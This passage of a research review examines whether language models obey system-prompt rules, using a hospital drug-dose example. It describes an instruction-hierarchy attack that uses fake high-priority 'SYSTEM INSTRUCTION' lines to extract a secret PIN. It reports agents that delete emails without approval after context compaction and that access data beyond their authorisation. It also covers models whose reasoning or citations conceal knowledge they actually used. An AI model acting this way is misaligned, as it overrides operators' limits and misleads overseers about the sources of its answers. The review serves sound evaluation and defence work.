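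Here $z_v$ is again a token's logit, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is the ordinary output with the system prompt. In the Velmarin example, the instruction widened the logit gap between "40" and "80" from 0.5 to 4.5. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the gap would become 6.5, and the share of "80" would fall from 1.1% to about 0.15%. Guidance amplifies whatever effect the prompt has, even if that effect is in the wrong direction.

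Guidance improved the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B across the tests but did little for the version with preference training. Asking a model to check and edit its own reply was less successful, with mixed results, and increasing the weight of the system prompt in the model's attention step barely helped.

In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in the output of tools. The standard Llama model carried out the attacker's task 4.24% of the time, and the model with both kinds of training never did. The reported percentages fit a set of 330 cases, and zero failures in that many cases is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%, even if the cases were independent. The trained model completed only 28% of the users' own tasks under attack.

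Developers have since trained much larger models in this way. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents the ranking of instructions as a key part of safe deployment. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe *IH-Challenge*, the training set behind that work. It is used in reinforcement learning to teach models to put system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, simple Python scripts grade the responses, whereas OpenAI's earlier method relied on other language models and made more mistakes.

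In one attack in *IH-Challenge*, the real system message contains a secret four-digit PIN. The attacking text defines any line starting with "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION" and a priority number as a system instruction. It then uses such lines, with priorities of 1000 and 1001, to request a full copy of the original system message. The role markers still show where the text came from, but the attack is difficult to handle because the text is worded as high-priority system instructions.

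Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this set, with new attacks generated during training. Its average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of general ability. Some of the tests were of a different kind from the training data, which suggests that what the model learned generalises beyond the training examples.

Larger models score higher still. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests 32 model configurations on conflicts between system and user messages and on conflicts between user messages and tool output. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 95.1%, 96.5% and 97.2% overall, and 90.2%, 93.1% and 97.5% on system–user conflicts alone. The tests differ too much to compare these scores directly with the 29.9% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged in *Control Illusion*. Within *IH-Benchmark*, however, the failure rate on system–user conflicts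 fell from 9.8% for Opus 4.5 to 2.5% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored 91.6% in its weakest category of system–user conflict.

### What happens inside the model

A low score could mean that a model doesn't detect the difference between a system rule and a user's rule, or that it does but follows the user anyway. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Language Models Choose Sides* by examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

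The first experiment tested eight open models on 41 pairs of opposing rules about language, format, wording and style. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with them. When the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

To measure how much the system label contributes, the researchers then compared this with a control in which both rules appeared in the user's message. Putting a rule in the system prompt instead raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B but lowered compliance by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B, probably because that model's chat template has no separate system role and adds the operator's text to the user's message.

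Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time, so the researchers examined it most closely. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations just before the model starts its reply and predicts which rule the model will follow. The best probe was right 97% of the time on a sample balanced between the two outcomes. A classifier with no access to the model, given only the identity of the rules, their positions and the style of wording, reached 80%, because the model nearly always follows some rules over others. The other 17 percentage points must come from information in the activations that those features don't capture.

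Because a probe can only show that information is present, the researchers tested whether it affects the outcome by adding a fixed vector to the activations at the model's twelfth layer while it wrote its replies. The vector was the average of four directions, each separating "follows the system" from "follows the user" for one pair of rules. Among the replies that remained coherent, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

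Compliance exceeded 65% in six of the eight combinations of rule and position but stayed close to zero in the other two. The direction that best separated compliance from non-compliance was nearly useless for changing the behaviour, producing only 15.6% compliance, so an accurate probe doesn't necessarily identify what drives the behaviour.

The experiment suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has an internal signal that predicts which of two conflicting instructions it will follow, and that changing this signal can change which one it follows. The causal evidence comes from a single small model and four pairs of rules about format and wording. Nobody has shown that the same signal determines whether a model uses an approved record.

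### Rules that compete within one prompt

A system prompt can also contain conflicting rules. Role markers can't settle such a conflict, because both rules come from the operator and have the same rank. Suppose the hospital's prompt includes "use only approved data" and, because staff complained about unhelpful replies, "always answer the question". When the search finds the Velmarin entry, "40 mg" satisfies both rules. When it finds nothing, the model can follow the first rule by replying "I can't find the record" or the second by giving a dose, which would be the 80 mg it learned in training.

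Each rule changes the logits. Suppose that with the first rule alone, the logit for replying that the record is missing is 3 higher than the logit for "80 mg", so the wrong dose has a probability of about 5%. If "always answer" adds 3 to the logit for "80 mg", the two logits are equal and the model gives the wrong dose half the time. Each rule has its intended effect, but here the effects cancel out. A tester who asks only about drugs in the records would never notice this problem.

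Geng and colleagues measured which rule wins when rank plays no part, by putting both rules in the user's message and averaging over the two orders. Their measure is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of replies that obey the first and the second rule. If 70% of replies are long and 10% are short, the bias towards length is 0.75. They found strong biases towards certain kinds of rule, and these biases persisted when the system prompt gave priority to the other rule. So the hospital can't assume that a model will treat "use only approved data" as the more important rule because a pharmacist would. If the model has a general tendency to give an answer, "always answer" starts with an advantage.

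The practical remedy is to remove the contradiction, for example by writing "answer every question for which the approved records contain an answer, and otherwise say that no record was found". Removing contradictions becomes harder as a prompt grows, because 20 rules form 190 pairs, and a pair may conflict only in a situation that the prompt's writer did not foresee.

### Long conversations and lost rules

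A model can become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation goes on, even though the rule is still in the text. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested this by having models generate ideas under a constraint over several turns. After each turn, the researchers checked whether the model could still recall the constraint and had another model judge whether its ideas obeyed it. Under prompts that put pressure on the constraint, recall stayed at its maximum, but the share of runs in which Gemini Flash-Lite broke the constraint rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. There were only 38 runs in each condition, but the gap between the models is large. Because models could recall constraints they had broken, asking an assistant to repeat its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

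In other cases, the rule disappears from the text the model receives. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, software often replaces the history with a summary, a step called context compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to instructions that a user gave earlier in the conversation. Its first test used an agent, a system in which the model chooses actions, such as reading or deleting an email, and software carries them out. The agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". A reported case of unwanted email deletion prompted the test.

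In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, in which the software summarised the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user message then told the agent to carry on but did not approve any deletion. After that message, the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions and dropped it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the sessions that kept it (8%) and 28 of those that dropped it (37%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30. One reason the deletions continued may be that a summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

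The main study placed 15 different instructions in long conversations and checked whether several summarising methods kept them. On average, 17% survived. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another.

A separate step that extracts standing instructions and adds them back after the summary kept more than 90% of them in all three of the study's main settings. With that step, models chose the compliant option in 93.4% to 96.3% of test questions, so keeping the instructions restored most of the compliance but left some failures.

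All these instructions came from users. If the hospital's software inserts the full system prompt again at every step, compaction can't remove "use only approved data". But it could still remove a pharmacist's mid-session message that the June edition of the records has been withdrawn. The agent would then have the general rule but no record that the June edition had lost approval.

### Agents that choose their own data

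"Use only approved data" restricts what an assistant writes and, if the assistant is an agent, also where it looks for information. If an agent finds no Velmarin entry in the approved records, it might search the hospital's shared drive or the web and find a dose there. It would then have a document to quote, which could make its answer look better supported than one from the model's training.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within a boundary that covers the data they may access, the tools they may use, the scope of their task and how long their actions may persist. Each of its 648 tasks can be completed within the boundary but also offers a tempting shortcut outside it. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. The agent can write the email using that record, but an agent that oversteps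 also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox.

The more capable models crossed the boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of runs and crossed the boundary in 57.1%. It completed the task without crossing the boundary in 39.9%. The most common violation was accessing data outside the boundary. The models with the lowest violation rates were often less able to do the task. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, crossed the boundary in 2.9% of runs but completed the task in only 26.9%.

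Crossing the boundary was usually avoidable, since for 86% of tasks at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without crossing it. Agent software that planned before acting lowered the crossing rate for three of the four models tested with it, but mostly because the agents completed far fewer tasks.

The task design inflates these rates, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use. The automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed the boundary, and tasks that repeatedly failed the filter went to human review. When trial agents ignored the temptation, the procedure had another model strengthen it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in these trials, also had the highest crossing rate in the final results, possibly partly because of this selection.

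The tasks also rarely include an explicit prohibition. A human checked 20 of them and found none. The agent has to infer from professional norms that it shouldn't open a manager's mailbox. The hospital's written rule would give the agent more guidance.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate with less strongly selected tasks. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents did something outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and software.

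More reasoning barely changed how often agents broke rules (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, agents broke rules more often under ordinary pressures, such as an inconvenient official procedure, than when documents contained malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). This may be because developers train models heavily to resist planted instructions and less to avoid shortcuts that look helpful. Another ordinary pressure is an instruction that sets incompatible goals without ranking them, as a prompt does when it says both "always answer" and "use only approved data".

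Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond what they were allowed to do in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, software, level of effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking improves behaviour, since the tasks that prompt a question may differ from the others, and the simulated user always refused improper requests. Adding a rule such as "if no record is found, ask the pharmacist" to the hospital's prompt is still sensible, because it gives the agent something useful to do when it can't answer.

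Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept any text that named or discouraged the forbidden action out of the tasks they expanded, so the 19.2% is not a failure rate for written rules. They also left the action technically possible, where a deployed system might block it with a permission check. The inbox test is closer to the hospital's case because its agent had an explicit instruction in view. The agent broke that instruction in none of 100 sessions before compaction. This is good evidence that clear instructions work on agents too, but the sample is small enough that the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

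### Hard tests and ordinary questions

Most of these figures come from deliberately difficult cases, so they may be a poor guide to normal use. Benchmarks concentrate on contradictions, distractions and attacks because easy questions would not distinguish between models. Most nurses want the approved dose and have no reason to argue with the system prompt. When nothing opposed the rule, all eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* obeyed at least 94% of the time, including the one that almost always sided with the user in a conflict. Failure rates in conflicts have also fallen a long way since GPT-4o, and better wording can prevent many of the remaining failures.

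This is a good reason to write the instruction carefully and choose a model whose developer has trained it to rank instructions. Suppose one in a thousand of the hospital's 10,000 daily questions conflicts with the system prompt. If the model fails in 2.5% of conflicts, as Opus 4.7 did in *IH-Benchmark*, they would cause about one violation every four days. If it fails in 70%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in *Control Illusion*, they would cause seven a day.

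But like the bound from a clean test run, this estimate covers only conflicts that resemble those in the test, and researchers are still finding new kinds. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into goals, which are what the model has to do, and constraints on how it does it. The paper found that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA left out a basic type of conflict, the kind between two goals. For example, the system prompt might tell the assistant to look up doses while the user tells it to do some other job instead. Training two recent open models on such examples significantly improved their handling of a wide range of realistic tasks that were not in the training data, and adding the examples to the existing sets also helped.

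Changing the form of the input can have a similar effect. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models on system prompts combined with images and compared the results with those from SysBench, a text-only test of system-prompt compliance. Models that did well on text did not reliably do well on images, even when the conflict had the same structure. Rules about visual content were the hardest category for almost every model, and only Claude Opus 4.7 performed evenly across all five categories. If the hospital's nurses began sending photographs of medication charts instead of typing questions, the compliance rate measured on typed questions would no longer reliably predict how often the model follows the rules.

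## Experiments on telling a model to ignore what it already knows

The instruction "use only approved data" requires a model not to use some of what it learned in training. When the search finds no record for Velmarin, the model complies only if the 80 mg dose it learned in training has no effect on its reply. Compliance is hard to measure with real drugs because approved records and training text usually agree, so a correct dose could have come from either.

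Telling a model to use only knowledge from before a certain date is very similar to telling it to use only approved data, but failures are easier to detect. If a model has to answer as of 2018 and its answer depends on something that happened in 2020, it has used forbidden knowledge. Researchers call this instruction a prompted knowledge cutoff and study it mainly because of forecasting. Testing a model's predictions on future events takes months or years, so many researchers use past events instead and tell the model to ignore what happened. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models often relied on later knowledge even when the prompt set an explicit date, on tasks that included predicting stocks and answering factual questions.

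The test is only meaningful if the model knows the forbidden fact. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates memorisation (having learned the fact) from leakage (using it when the instruction rules it out). A model that never learned the 80 mg figure can't leak it, so the hospital would learn nothing from testing the rule on that model.

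### Direct and indirect knowledge

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B with two strictly worded prompts. One told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, even if it seemed obvious. They used three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about direct facts, such as who the US president is. With a cutoff in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden, not Donald Trump. The average success rate was about 82.5%.
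- 303 questions about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The average was about 70.0%.
- 689 questions in which the forbidden fact only influences the answer. The average was about 19.2%.

One question in the third set asks what year the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a cutoff of 2018. The organisers had planned them for 2020 and postponed them to 2021 because of COVID-19. A model with no knowledge after 2018 would rely on the four-year cycle and answer 2020. To give the same answer, a model that knows about the postponement has to recognise that "2021" depends on a pandemic the question doesn't mention, discard that answer and work out what people expected in 2018. But it can produce "2021" without any of these steps, because the training text often gives that year next to the name of the Games. The instruction may make the model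 less likely to write about the pandemic, but the number 2021 contains no sign of its connection to the pandemic.

The same problem could arise if the nurse asks how many 40 mg tablets of Velmarin a patient needs for a week. The answer is 7 based on the dose in the record and 14 based on the dose in the training text. If the assistant answers "14", it has used the wrong dose without stating it.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. For word meanings, Gao and colleagues counted even a slight shift towards the older definition as a success. Some of the indirect questions are also odd. One asks a model told to act as if its knowledge ends in 2004 when the YouTube Partner Program launched. The expected answer is "never launched", although the question implies that the program exists.

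In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran one of the prompts on GPT-4o and got very different results. With the cutoff, GPT-4o changed its answers to 56.7% of indirect questions, compared with 14.4% in the original study. It succeeded on 64.7% of direct facts, compared with 85.5%. Asai and colleagues had removed questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. Indirect questions were still harder than direct ones for all three models they tested, but the gap was much smaller than in the original study's averages.

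### Simulated and true ignorance

Counting changed answers misses cases in which forbidden knowledge makes a model more confident without changing its answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for this by asking nine models to forecast yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. (The abstract gives 477 questions and the methods section 470.) They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

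$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The models had to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. For about 200 of the questions, the outcome was public before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably learned it and had to act as if they had not. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance. For about 276 others, the outcome came after all the models' training data ended, which they call true ignorance. The gap between the two is

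$$\Delta = \bar{B}_{\text{true ignorance}} - \bar{B}_{\text{simulated ignorance}}$$

where the bar means an average over questions. If the instruction worked and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the gap would be about zero.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are more deeply encoded in the weights. If they are right, the hospital's instruction would be least effective for the doses that appear most often in the training text.

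The record of human forecasters on Metaculus suggests that the later questions were not much harder to forecast than the earlier ones. In the first two weeks after each question opened, people scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the gaps they report average about 0.07 across the nine models. Greater difficulty, as measured by the human scores, would account for only about a sixth of that.

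They also compared two models on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended around the start of 2025 and GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024, so only DeepSeek could have learned the outcomes of questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024. On those questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither could have learned, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it doesn't seem to be the better forecaster in general.

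The questions were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain this result. But the comparison covers only two models and one quarter, and Li and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. DeepSeek's training data also included more of the news leading up to each outcome, which could have improved its forecasts even if it had never learned the outcome. Using that news would also have broken the instruction, which ruled out everything after 2022. The comparison is good evidence that forbidden knowledge affected the forecasts, but weak evidence of how large the effect was.

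*WorldReasoner* (2026) supports the general pattern, though it did not test any instruction to ignore knowledge. Models given only the question and no search tools performed worse on questions that began after their training data ended.

The date a model's training data ends is uncertain. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt stated a November 2023 cutoff, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that the model might have guessed, because the press had already discussed a November visit. If it did not guess, it had the information even when it denied that there was a public record.

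Errors of this kind would probably make the gap in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* too small, because they would put questions the model knows something about into the group it supposedly knows nothing about. For example, one question in that group was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a November 2024 report in its reasoning, despite the instruction to use nothing from after 2022.

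### Not mentioning and not using

Such open violations were rare. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for information that became available only after the cutoff. GPT-4o found none in 98.8% of the texts from the three models trained to reason at length, and none in 98.2% of those from the other six. People who checked a sample of 36 texts agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 94% of the time.

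The reasoning models nevertheless had the larger gap, at 0.086 against 0.064 when the models answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when the prompt asked for written reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards both clean reasoning and correct answers, so these models learn to write acceptable arguments for outcomes they already know. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models had learned more of the outcomes, or learned them better, so the same instruction had more knowledge to suppress. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the two groups of models differ in more than their training to reason.

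Reasoning that didn't mention the forbidden knowledge was poor evidence that the forecast was free of it. The model produces its reasoning and its forecast in separate steps, so an instruction can make it very unlikely to write "the ceasefire failed" while the same knowledge still makes it more likely to forecast a 4% chance of the ceasefire holding than a 20% chance.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information appeared in models' written explanations of their predictions. They split each explanation into separate claims, checked when each claim became public, and estimated its influence on the prediction by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. With only a date instruction, the influence-weighted share of claims that relied on later information was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude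 Sonnet 4. On questions whose outcomes the models could not have learned, the figures were 0.6% or lower. These rates are low, but the method can only detect knowledge that the model writes down.

A model's output can also include forbidden information and still end with the right answer. In one example from Asai and colleagues, a model is told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2020, and is asked whether El Salvador uses bitcoin as legal tender. Its reasoning includes the legislature's vote for this on 9 June 2021, followed by a statement that it has no information from after 2020. Its final answer is "No", which the test counts as a success.

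Suppose the hospital's software checks each reply for "80 mg" when the assistant has failed to find a record. It would catch "I can't find an approved record, but the usual dose is 80 mg" but miss "14 tablets", which could do more harm because the nurse has no sign that anything is missing. Asking for an explanation wouldn't solve this, because the assistant could justify 14 tablets with a general remark about how such drugs are usually prescribed.

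### What better wording and training achieve

The wording of an instruction still matters. Ding and colleagues found that "use only information available before May 1, 2009" consistently caused less leakage than "assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same boundary. Putting the restriction before the question also worked markedly better than putting it after. Both results are encouraging for the hospital, whose rule is explicit and comes first. But Ding and colleagues also take them as a sign that the model is "conditioned, not verified", because a procedure that checked each fact against the date would give the same result for either wording.

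Asai and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the model write one or two short sentences before its answer. The first states the cutoff, and the second gives any relevant facts with their years. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes these sentences.

The test used Llama-3.3-70B and 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards, for which the model had already given the correct years. The model was then given a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The correct answer was "No". On average, the model failed to give that answer 28.0% of the time with the ordinary instruction and 10.5% of the time with both added sentences, which is a big improvement for a change that requires no training and very little computation.

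About one answer in ten still depended on an event the model should have ignored. The test may also overstate how well the new prompt works, because the correct answer was "No" at every cutoff tested. A prompt that made the model more likely to say "No" would score well even if the model also started denying events from before the cutoff. Similarly, a hospital assistant that always answered "no record found" would pass any test made up only of missing records.

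The model sometimes stated the rule and then broke it. In another example from Asai and colleagues, the model had to define "flash mob" as of 2002, before the term had a dictionary definition. It first wrote that its knowledge was limited to information available before 2003, and then gave the modern definition. They warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

More recent models also leak. Ding and colleagues asked about events with the cutoff set 1, 14 or 30 days earlier. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the actual outcome 22% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. Their measure counts every correct outcome as a leak, although a well-informed person could sometimes guess it the day before. With the 30-day cutoff, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right only 7% and 5% of the time, while Gemini was right 41% of the time. Guessing is unlikely to explain much of Gemini's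 figure when the other two models were so rarely right.

Training can reduce leakage much further. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether proposed answers respected a cutoff and to explain why. Its leakage on these short-answer questions fell from 76.75% to 0.75%. The training helped less with longer, encyclopedia-style text, where the share of claims that leaked fell from 21.8% to 14.0%.

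*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a model that wrote several answers to each question. Training rewarded accuracy only if none of the answers contained a leaked claim. Otherwise, an answer with $n$ leaked claims received a reward of $e^{-0.5n}$, which is 1 for no leaks and about 0.61 for one. The paper proves, under several assumptions, that this training moves the model towards leak-free answers. In experiments, it reduced leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

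Zhang and Stadie argue that deleting knowledge from the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the same fact can be allowed for one cutoff and forbidden for another. The hospital has a similar difficulty if it withdraws one edition of its records and approves another, because a figure may be forbidden in June and approved in July while the weights stay the same.

### Conflicting results on step-by-step reasoning

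The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model to reason before it answers makes it check dates. The table shows how often models obeyed the cutoff with and without a request to think step by step. The figures for Ding and colleagues are 100% minus the leakage rate, and those for Asai and colleagues' indirect questions count only answers that are correct under the cutoff.

| Study and type of question | Model | Without the request | With the request |
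|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues, indirect | GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Asai and colleagues, indirect | Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% |
| Asai and colleagues, indirect | gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Asai and colleagues, historical events | Llama-3.3-70B | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Ding and colleagues, event outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Ding and colleagues, event outcomes | Qwen2.5-14B | 30.2% | 37.8% |

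Gao and colleagues found that models trained to reason did much better. On the indirect questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning models. They also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning had very little effect once the cutoff instruction was in place.

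Part of the disagreement may come from the type of question. If a question names an event, recalling the event's date helps because the model can compare it with the cutoff. Asai and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on indirect questions because the same recall can bring up a later fact that leads to the wrong answer. When a model had to answer the YouTube question step by step, it recalled that the program launched in 2007 and chose that year, although it was supposed to use only knowledge up to 2004.

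"Reasoning" also refers to two different things in these studies. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 were trained extensively to work through problems, whereas GPT-4o was only asked to think step by step. Long training may help a model work out what people would have expected in 2018 even if a one-line request does not.

The two studies also scored answers differently. Suppose an event did not happen. A model that knew nothing about it would give it a 30% chance, and the same model, knowing the outcome but told to ignore it, gives it 10%. Both answers would count as "No" on a multiple-choice test, so no leak would show, but the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.01. Reasoning could therefore correct the choices that Gao and colleagues counted without removing the advantage that Li and colleagues measured. These explanations are tentative because no study has varied the type of question, the kind of reasoning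 and the scoring separately on the same models. The hospital would have to test whether step-by-step reasoning helps with its own questions.

### From dates to approved records

The results on dates apply most closely when the search for a record fails and the forbidden dose is the only one available to the model. The hospital has one advantage, though, because it can tell the assistant to say that it found no record, whereas the multiple-choice questions and forecasts required an answer. Reporting that no record was found also doesn't require the model to reconstruct what people believed in 2018.

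The date experiments are a much weaker guide to what an assistant does when its search succeeds, because the right dose is then in the text, whereas most of the date experiments supplied no alternative to the forbidden fact. Their leakage rates therefore don't estimate how often an assistant would ignore a record it has been given. Models do sometimes answer from memory even when they have the relevant passage, but measuring how often requires experiments that supply one.

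Two of the studies did supply documents, by adding a web search limited to pages from before the cutoff. In *TEMPO*, the search had mixed effects. When models predicted athletes' salaries, it reduced leaked claims from 11.9% to 3.7% for one Qwen model and raised them from 8.1% to 18.2% for another. Zhang, Chen and Stadie found that the search increased leakage in all three of their models. On questions whose outcomes the models could not have learned in training, information from after the cutoff made up 17% to 19% of the claims, weighted by influence. That information must have come from the retrieved pages, some of which had wrong dates or later edits.

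A hospital controls its own records much better than a search engine controls the dates of web pages, so it should be able to make this kind of error far rarer. But if the search still returned a withdrawn Velmarin entry, the same failure would occur even if the assistant followed its instruction perfectly.

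## Experiments on whether answers and citations come from the supplied records

When the search finds the Velmarin entry, the right dose is in the text the model receives, and the reply will probably say "40 mg". The hospital also wants that figure to have come from the record. The reply alone may not show whether it did, because several different failures can produce similar sentences:

- The reply makes a claim that no record supports, such as "take with food" when the entry doesn't mention food.
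- The reply misreports the record or leaves part of it out. It might give 40 mg but omit the line that halves the dose for patients with kidney disease.
- The reply gives the right dose, but the model took it from its training.
- The reply cites a record that had no influence on the claim.

A pharmacist who checks an answer against the record can find invented advice, a wrong figure or a missing line, but can't tell whether a matching dose came from the record or from the model's training.

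### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. They give the example of a model that receives a passage reading "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model can answer "Berlin" and cite the passage whether it took the answer from there or already knew it. If it already knew the answer and then attached a matching passage, the citation is post-rationalised. Such a citation can also be incorrect, for example if the model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

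An answer that comes from the supplied records and cites them faithfully can still be false. If the hospital's record listed a dose as "400 mg" because of a typing error, the model could copy the figure, cite the record faithfully and still give the wrong dose.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages to cite. Wallat and colleagues describe these citations as unfaithful by design, because the search that picks them plays no part in producing the answer. If a model sees the passages first and writes its citations along with the answer, the citations may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

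They tested this second arrangement on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took short phrases that had carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different passage. The model shouldn't cite a passage because of an added phrase, since a bare phrase supports no claim.

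They asked the questions again and looked at the answers that repeated the phrase. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

The higher figures come from conditions designed to provoke the error. A relevant passage with the right phrase added might also reasonably count as weak support. The test doesn't show where the answers came from, because the passage that supported the answer could still be in the prompt, and the model may have used that passage and cited the other. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it covers only one model, from 2024.

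### Changing the record and asking again

Suppose the training text had also given 40 mg for Velmarin. The reply "40 mg" would then be right whether it came from the record or from memory. To tell the two apart, the hospital could change a copy of the record to 45 mg and ask again. The model would answer 45 mg if it depended on the record and 40 mg if it relied on memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method on six open models, with 800 factual questions for each:

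1. The model received a question and five retrieved passages, and wrote an answer with citations.
2. A program looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It excluded values that also appeared in the question.
3. The program replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and their titles.
4. The model answered the same question from the altered passages. The researchers attributed the claim to the passages if the false value came back, and to memory if the original came back. They discarded cases in which neither value appeared.

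In one case, the altered passages gave 1967 as the year the first iPhone came out, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. In another, they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the same model answered 1037, the original date, and cited two of the passages.

The table shows the share of claims that came from memory, with 95% confidence intervals, and how many of those claims carried a citation.

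| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Claims from memory with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
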